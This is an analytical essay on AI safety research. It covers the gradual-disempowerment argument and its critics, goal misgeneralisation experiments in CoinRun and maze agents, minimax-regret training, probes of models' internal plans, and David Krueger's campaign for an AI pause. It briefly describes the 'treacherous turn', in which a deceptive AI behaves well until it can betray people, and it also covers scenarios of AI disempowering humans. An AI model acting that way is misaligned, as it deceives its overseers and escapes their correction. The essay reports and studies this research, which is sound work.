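Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing. One obvious measure is the share of national income that goes to people, but Duvenaud points out that any such measure would become a target, and that hybrids of humans and AI might campaign to count as human. Other signs are ambiguous. For example, a politician who relies on an AI adviser may be serving voters better or handing power to the AI. One co-author, Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, has been working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would turn vague claims about disempowerment into questions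 that forecasters can answer.

The paper's remedies include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue for people's benefit, speeding up democratic processes and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that "no one has a concrete plausible plan". Their premise about competition is a problem for most of these remedies. For example, a country that taxes AI heavily puts itself at a disadvantage unless its rivals do the same.

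This is why Duvenaud considers international coordination so important, although he also fears a world government that locks in bad policies. He would support a general agreement to delay more powerful AI but doubts it will happen. From June 2025 to March 2026 he also advised Workshop Labs, a start-up that planned to give people AI models trained on their own knowledge, so that they would earn the wages when a model did their work. He thought this would help only for a while, since the value of that knowledge would eventually fall to zero, and that it might even speed up automation. Thinking Machines has since bought the company.

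### Objections and replies

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, objected on the forum that AI systems aligned with their users should warn them about all this. Duvenaud admitted that the paper had not directly addressed this objection, but replied that a warning only helps people who can act on it together. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or find cleverer ways to threaten one another. Duvenaud is not sure which, and thinks the question is whether collective problems get easier or harder "as everyone gets smarter together". As evidence for pessimism, he points to the heads of the AI companies, who believed that AI could be catastrophic and started competing labs anyway, though they did not have superhuman advisers. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI systems that helped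 them organise against the government.

Another objection is that people would own the AI companies and so receive the profits. Duvenaud compares these owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which had the land and the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. But by his own account the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer, which is far from an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe would also require the institutions of a machine economy to stop respecting human property or to tax it away. Duvenaud says he has no "slam-dunk story" for this, and it seems to be the weakest step in the argument. He is more convincing on inequality, since someone who owns nothing and cannot earn a wage has no way to start again.

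People would also still have the vote, but Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find that competition leaves them no workable way to do it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to make democratic leaders take away people's rights. At a 2025 workshop that Duvenaud helped to organise, one speaker argued that competition between states limits what they can spend on welfare. Another participant replied with a model in which two rival powers continue to spend heavily on welfare. Whether competition limits welfare spending may therefore depend on how many states are competing.

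In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and predict that it will take decades to transform the economy. Rapid improvements in AI models would not refute them, because they distinguish inventing a technology from adopting it. A slow transition would give people more time to respond, but it does not answer the argument about gradual disempowerment, which already describes a gradual process. Their prediction that people and organisations will stay in control conflicts with that argument more directly. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, so institutions would still need people. But Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what comes after that stage, when much of what worries Duvenaud would happen.

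Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help a small group seize power, guessed in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that gradual disempowerment was about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also argued that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because people are selfish and often incompetent, and asked why society could not deal with the problems as they emerged.

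Duvenaud agrees with some of this. He thinks a good future probably involves handing over most decisions, as long as people would approve of the results if asked. He also thinks people will most likely lose some influence gradually and then lose the rest quickly, through a coup or a failure of alignment. But he makes a good point about timing. If the argument is right, the longer people wait, the less power they will have to fix anything.

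*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that this and similar scenarios assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a fair point, because mass unemployment and political conflict could disrupt the investment and supply chains that AI depends on, and the process might stall. The result might still be bad, but it would be different from the future Kulveit and colleagues describe.

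Duvenaud brought gradual disempowerment to a wider public with an article in The Guardian, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises. CBS News followed in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. It is less clear what a funder should pay for. On the forum, Duvenaud compared the subject with research on the "treacherous turn", in which a deceptive AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to betray people. He thought that research still had too little money, and called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline".

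### Probability, forecasting and LawZero

Kulveit and colleagues base the disempowerment argument on incentives and history, as a political economist might. They do not specify a prior, calculate a posterior or use any other probabilistic method.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud put the chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100 at 70–80%. This is a personal judgement that covers sudden disasters as well as gradual ones, and it depends heavily on what he counts as a disaster. He said the figure would be only 5–10% if he were happy with a future of competing machines that flourished without people. Most of his pessimism is about who or what will win a long competition, and whether the winners will care about anything that people care about.

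One part of the argument resembles the problem of clean test prompts. All of recorded history comes from times when rulers needed people, so it may be a poor guide to a time when they do not. Duvenaud gives the example of a turkey that takes each day's feeding as evidence that the farmer is on its side. A Bayesian would recognise this as a distribution shift, but the turkey's mistake is easy to see without doctoral training at Cambridge.

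His forecasting work is closer to his training. In August 2025 he was working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, and a few others to build language models trained only on text written before a cut-off date, such as 1930. They can then measure the probability such a model assigns to a real headline from 1940, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. If a forecasting method works on the past, they can apply it to a model trained on data up to 2025 and ask about 2035. Duvenaud hopes to learn which kinds of prediction deserve confidence, which amounts to checking calibration on past cases. A major difficulty is that later text keeps getting into the training data. The method may also work less well in future if history speeds up, as he expects.

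LawZero, a safety institute in Montreal, may be another link to Duvenaud's earlier Bayesian work. LawZero lists Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, as its scientific director. Bengio wants to build a system that weighs many possible explanations of the data instead of trusting one, which is a Bayesian idea. SiliconANGLE reported in June 2025 that the system could estimate the probability that an AI agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

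LawZero's website lists Duvenaud, but his biography there does not state a role at the institute. He is probably an outside adviser, since the list also includes outsiders such as AISI's chief scientist and the head of METR, which evaluates AI models. The biography does not connect him with LawZero's Bayesian approach, but it mentions that he led the evaluations team at Anthropic, which would be reason enough for a safety institute to want his advice.

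## The Krueger AI Safety Lab, its former members and their work in policy

In 2012 David Krueger, one of Duvenaud's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment*, watched Geoff Hinton's online lectures and concluded that deep learning might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that he then went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, hoping the experts had good reasons not to fear human extinction, but found that hardly anyone had thought about it.

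Krueger taught at Cambridge from June 2021 to September 2024. His group, the Krueger AI Safety Lab (KASL), belonged to the same laboratory as the Machine Learning Group, so its students worked beside experts on Gaussian processes. But Krueger had trained in deep learning, under Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville, according to Mila's *David Scott Krueger*. KASL is therefore a useful comparison for Gal and Duvenaud, who both had Bayesian supervisors.

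The comparison is imperfect. Krueger knew something of the methods before he arrived, since an online bibliography, *David Krueger*, includes a 2017 paper called "Bayesian Hypernetworks". One of his doctoral students, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, also worked with Richard Turner of the Cambridge group. Anyone who applied to a lab with "AI Safety" in its name was probably already worried about the subject.

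### Goal misgeneralisation

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, rewarding it when it does what its designers want. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent may become incompetent, or it may stay competent but pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. It is potentially worse, because an incompetent agent only causes accidents.

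*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) gave the first experimental examples of goal misgeneralization. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

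A success rate can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the trained agent collected 59% of the randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.5%. The baseline presumably scored that high because any agent that runs through a level bumps into many coins.

The maze experiments had similar results. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They trained another mouse to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which is hard to call a mistake because nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

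A further test showed that the two parts of the CoinRun agent had learned different wrong goals. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic gave high scores to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. The researchers then made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, the actor went through it and kept going right, away from the spot the critic rated highest.

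More varied training data fixed much of the fault in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. Rohin Shah and his co-authors replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Adding variety was less effective in the maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the corner, and the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A program generated new levels for both games, so the original training data was already varied, but not in where the coin or cheese appeared. A developer who doesn't know which wrong goal to expect may not know which kind of variety to add.

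### A Bayesian definition

Krueger joined the project after its first public version. One of his contributions was a definition of goal misgeneralisation, adapted from work by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, and it is the most Bayesian thing in the paper. It compares two explanations of an agent's path, τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal R, and the other is that it was a "device" following some rule d without a goal:

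p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) p(d)

Each sum weights the likelihoods by a prior. If the agent earns little reward in the new environment but p_agent is larger than p_device, it has misgeneralised its goal. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the goals it may have been pursuing.

In a simplified example, a mouse walks ten squares along the only direct route to an empty corner. A device that chose among four directions at random would take this route with probability (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. A mouse heading straight for one of 50 squares, all equally likely beforehand, would take it with probability 1/50. The route is therefore about 20,000 times more likely if the mouse had a goal, and the goal was evidently the corner.

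In the researchers' small grid world, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that an agent walking to its target's old location was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck. Langosco and colleagues admit that the definition is hard to use on anything bigger, because nobody has a good prior over goals and the sums soon become too large to compute.

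### Training for the worst case

In 2025 Krueger and others tried to prevent goal misgeneralization instead of relying on training that happened to be varied enough. Karim Abdel Sadek had worked on the project as a KASL intern, according to ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why ordinary training misses the problem.

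If the intended goal and the wrong goal lead to different behaviour in 1% of the training levels, and the highest possible reward is 1, a mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.01. If training stops once the mouse is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can stop with this mouse. When the mouse is used after training, the cheese may nearly always be somewhere else, and the mouse could lose almost all the reward.

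Their alternative uses regret, which is the best reward achievable in a level minus the reward the agent actually gets. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and training tries to make that maximum as small as possible:

minimise over agents: max over levels [best reward − agent's reward]

The adversary can now choose only levels where the cheese is away from the corner. The mouse's regret on those levels is close to 1, so training has to correct its behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent can see which level it is in and is within ε of the ideal solution, it loses at most ε on average over any mixture of those levels it later meets.

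Ordinary training averages over a fixed set of levels, much as a Bayesian averages over a prior. Minimax regret does not require probabilities for the levels. A Bayesian could fairly blame the prior rather than the averaging, but a developer who does not know how often the cheese will move has some reason to prefer minimax regret.

The researchers tested the idea in three grid mazes, varying the share of revealing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

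| Maze | Intended goal | Likely wrong goal | Revealing levels needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method the researchers tried learned the right goal when 1% of levels were revealing. The best method learned it in all three mazes even with one revealing level in 100,000. But the researchers gave that method the best achievable reward for each level, which they calculated with a program that solves the maze. No such program exists for running a company or writing software. When the same method had to estimate the best reward from its own past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests, where it rarely got a high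 score and so estimated the best reward poorly.

The guarantee also covers only levels the adversary can reach, and only if the reward is correct in them. If nobody included long tasks in other languages, the adversary won't find them. So minimax regret makes much better use of rare warnings, but people still have to think of the situations to include.

### Looking inside trained models

All of these tests measure an agent's behaviour. KASL's members also studied networks' internal representations, which might reveal a problem before it affects behaviour.

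In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a language model retains information about when it learned something. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced the names with random strings and divided the people into six batches. They then trained a small model on one batch after another. When they asked the model about these aliases and averaged its internal activity for each batch, the six averages fell along a line in the order of training.

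A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activity, could tell first-batch aliases from last-batch ones more than 90% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers tested it on aliases they had held back from its training. Another 30 passes through all the batches mixed together reduced the score to about 63%, still above chance. Most of the effect remained after Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced the batches on measures of confidence and several other statistics, which suggests that the model was not simply more confident about recent facts.

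In a version with two batches, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained the model to report which batch an alias came from, and it was right about 80% of the time for new aliases. This could matter because some researchers change a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. A model that could identify its recent beliefs might recognise the planted ones and resist them, a possibility they raise for future work. They had to train the model to report its history, and they used artificial facts and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Despite Turner's involvement, the methods draw little on Bayesian statistics.

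*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one permanently stuck. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers had not given it a separate model of how the game works. It appeared to plan ahead, but learned habits might have produced the same moves without planning.

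The team trained probes to read, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Together these predictions formed a readable plan. The plan often began at the boxes and the targets and grew towards the middle, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. The agent's plans improved when the researchers made it stand still for the first five steps.

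To test whether the agent uses the plan they had read, the team tried changing it. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the agent's internal activity to make it plan the long one. In the network's last layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's own route and 80.6% for the route of a box, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random alterations of a similar size. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans, at least in Sokoban. The researchers also found signs of planning in a second game and a second kind of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

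### The lab's people

The Sokoban team included people from different parts of Cambridge machine learning. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had a PhD from Cambridge, was by then at the safety non-profit FAR AI. Stephen Chung and Usman Anwar were still at Cambridge. According to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*, Anwar was a doctoral student there in 2024 and had two fellowships for AI safety research.

Krasheninnikov was also still a doctoral student in January 2026, according to his own page, more than a year after Krueger had left. He thinks AI systems may be able to do everything people do on computers within the next decade, and he hopes to prevent their spread from causing humanity to lose control of its future. He had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley before coming to Cambridge, so he too arrived with an interest in safety. Abdel Sadek visited from the University of Amsterdam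 and later moved to Berkeley.

### Two routes into government

While still at Cambridge, Krueger was a research director at the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI. By his own account he was there from September to December 2023, but Mattila writes in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that he left in early 2024 after six months. Earlier in 2023 he had initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, according to *Evitable*, a fundraising page on Manifund. The one-sentence statement ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war, and many leading AI scientists and company heads signed it.

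As senior policy adviser to the British secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and helped to create the AI Safety Summit and the national supercomputing programme, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. When he left the civil service in August 2024, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said he had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported.

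Rajkumar then became a vice-chair for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells companies how to comply with the EU's AI law. In November 2025 he was a visiting fellow at Oxford and still a doctoral candidate at Cambridge. His link to KASL is looser than his link to Cambridge. He wrote a paper with Krueger, Krasheninnikov, Langosco and 18 others, which is listed on CSER's *David Krueger* page, but that does not make him a member of the lab. He had taken a master's degree in Montreal and done research at Mila, where Krueger trained, so Montreal may have shaped his interests as much as Cambridge did.

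### Evitable and the case for stopping

While at Cambridge, Krueger wrote in a statement (Future of Life Institute, *David Krueger*) that advanced AI was an unprecedented problem of global coordination and that he thought technical research was unlikely to be decisive. In 2025, by then at the University of Montreal, he founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns to end the race to superintelligence. He is on leave from the university for 2026.

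Krueger's founding essay, *AI is not inevitable*, argues that although people may not lose control of superhuman AI, the risk is big and not worth taking if there is any "non-horrible" way to avoid it. He proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He considers this feasible because chipmaking depends on a concentrated supply chain, and he points to the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent. He argues that superintelligence might even be easier to stop, since nobody has it yet.

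Krueger has told Mattila that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. His argument for a halt would work even if the risk were 5%, as long as stopping is tolerable and actually reduces the risk. Rejecting his forecast is therefore not enough to refute the argument, and the main disagreement is about how harmful a halt would be and whether it would last.

That dispute became public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Krueger welcomed the call but said the plans were not "going far enough, fast enough" (Vennavally-Rao, *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, 2026). He wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on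 frontier AI because he doesn't believe researchers know how to use the time a slowdown would give them. In August, he had told Democracy Now!, "We just don't know how to build it safely" (*Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI*, 2026).

Amodei's side has a good case even if Krueger is right about the danger. A few companies can begin to slow down without waiting for a treaty, and their safety researchers can keep studying the most capable models. An indefinite moratorium gives up whatever medicines and other benefits the next models would bring, and it depends on rival governments policing one another for as long as it lasts. If one government cheats, the least cautious developer ends up ahead.

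In November 2026, Krueger and a team of researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause to address the problem of cheating. Krueger (2026) explains in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that factories would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. People could keep using today's AI, but a stolen chip could not be used to build stronger AI. The team estimates that governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips.

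This is a serious reply, and it considerably reduces the downsides of a halt. But the remaining 0.1% of chips may matter. If the world had 20 million AI chips, that would be 20,000, which is enough to train a large model, if not one at the frontier. Somebody would also have to decide which models to approve. Mattila, who is sceptical of both doomsday scenarios and political overreach, would presumably not want to give any government that much power.

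Krueger also claims that the public agrees with him. Of 41 local measures on data centres in the November 2026 US elections, 40 went against the industry, and he reads this as a vote for pausing AI itself. Evitable had planned to make the elections a "referendum" on frontier AI, so he is hardly a neutral interpreter. The polls he cites, in which Americans of all parties favour a pause, are better evidence than the ballot measures, because people can vote against a data centre over their electricity bills.
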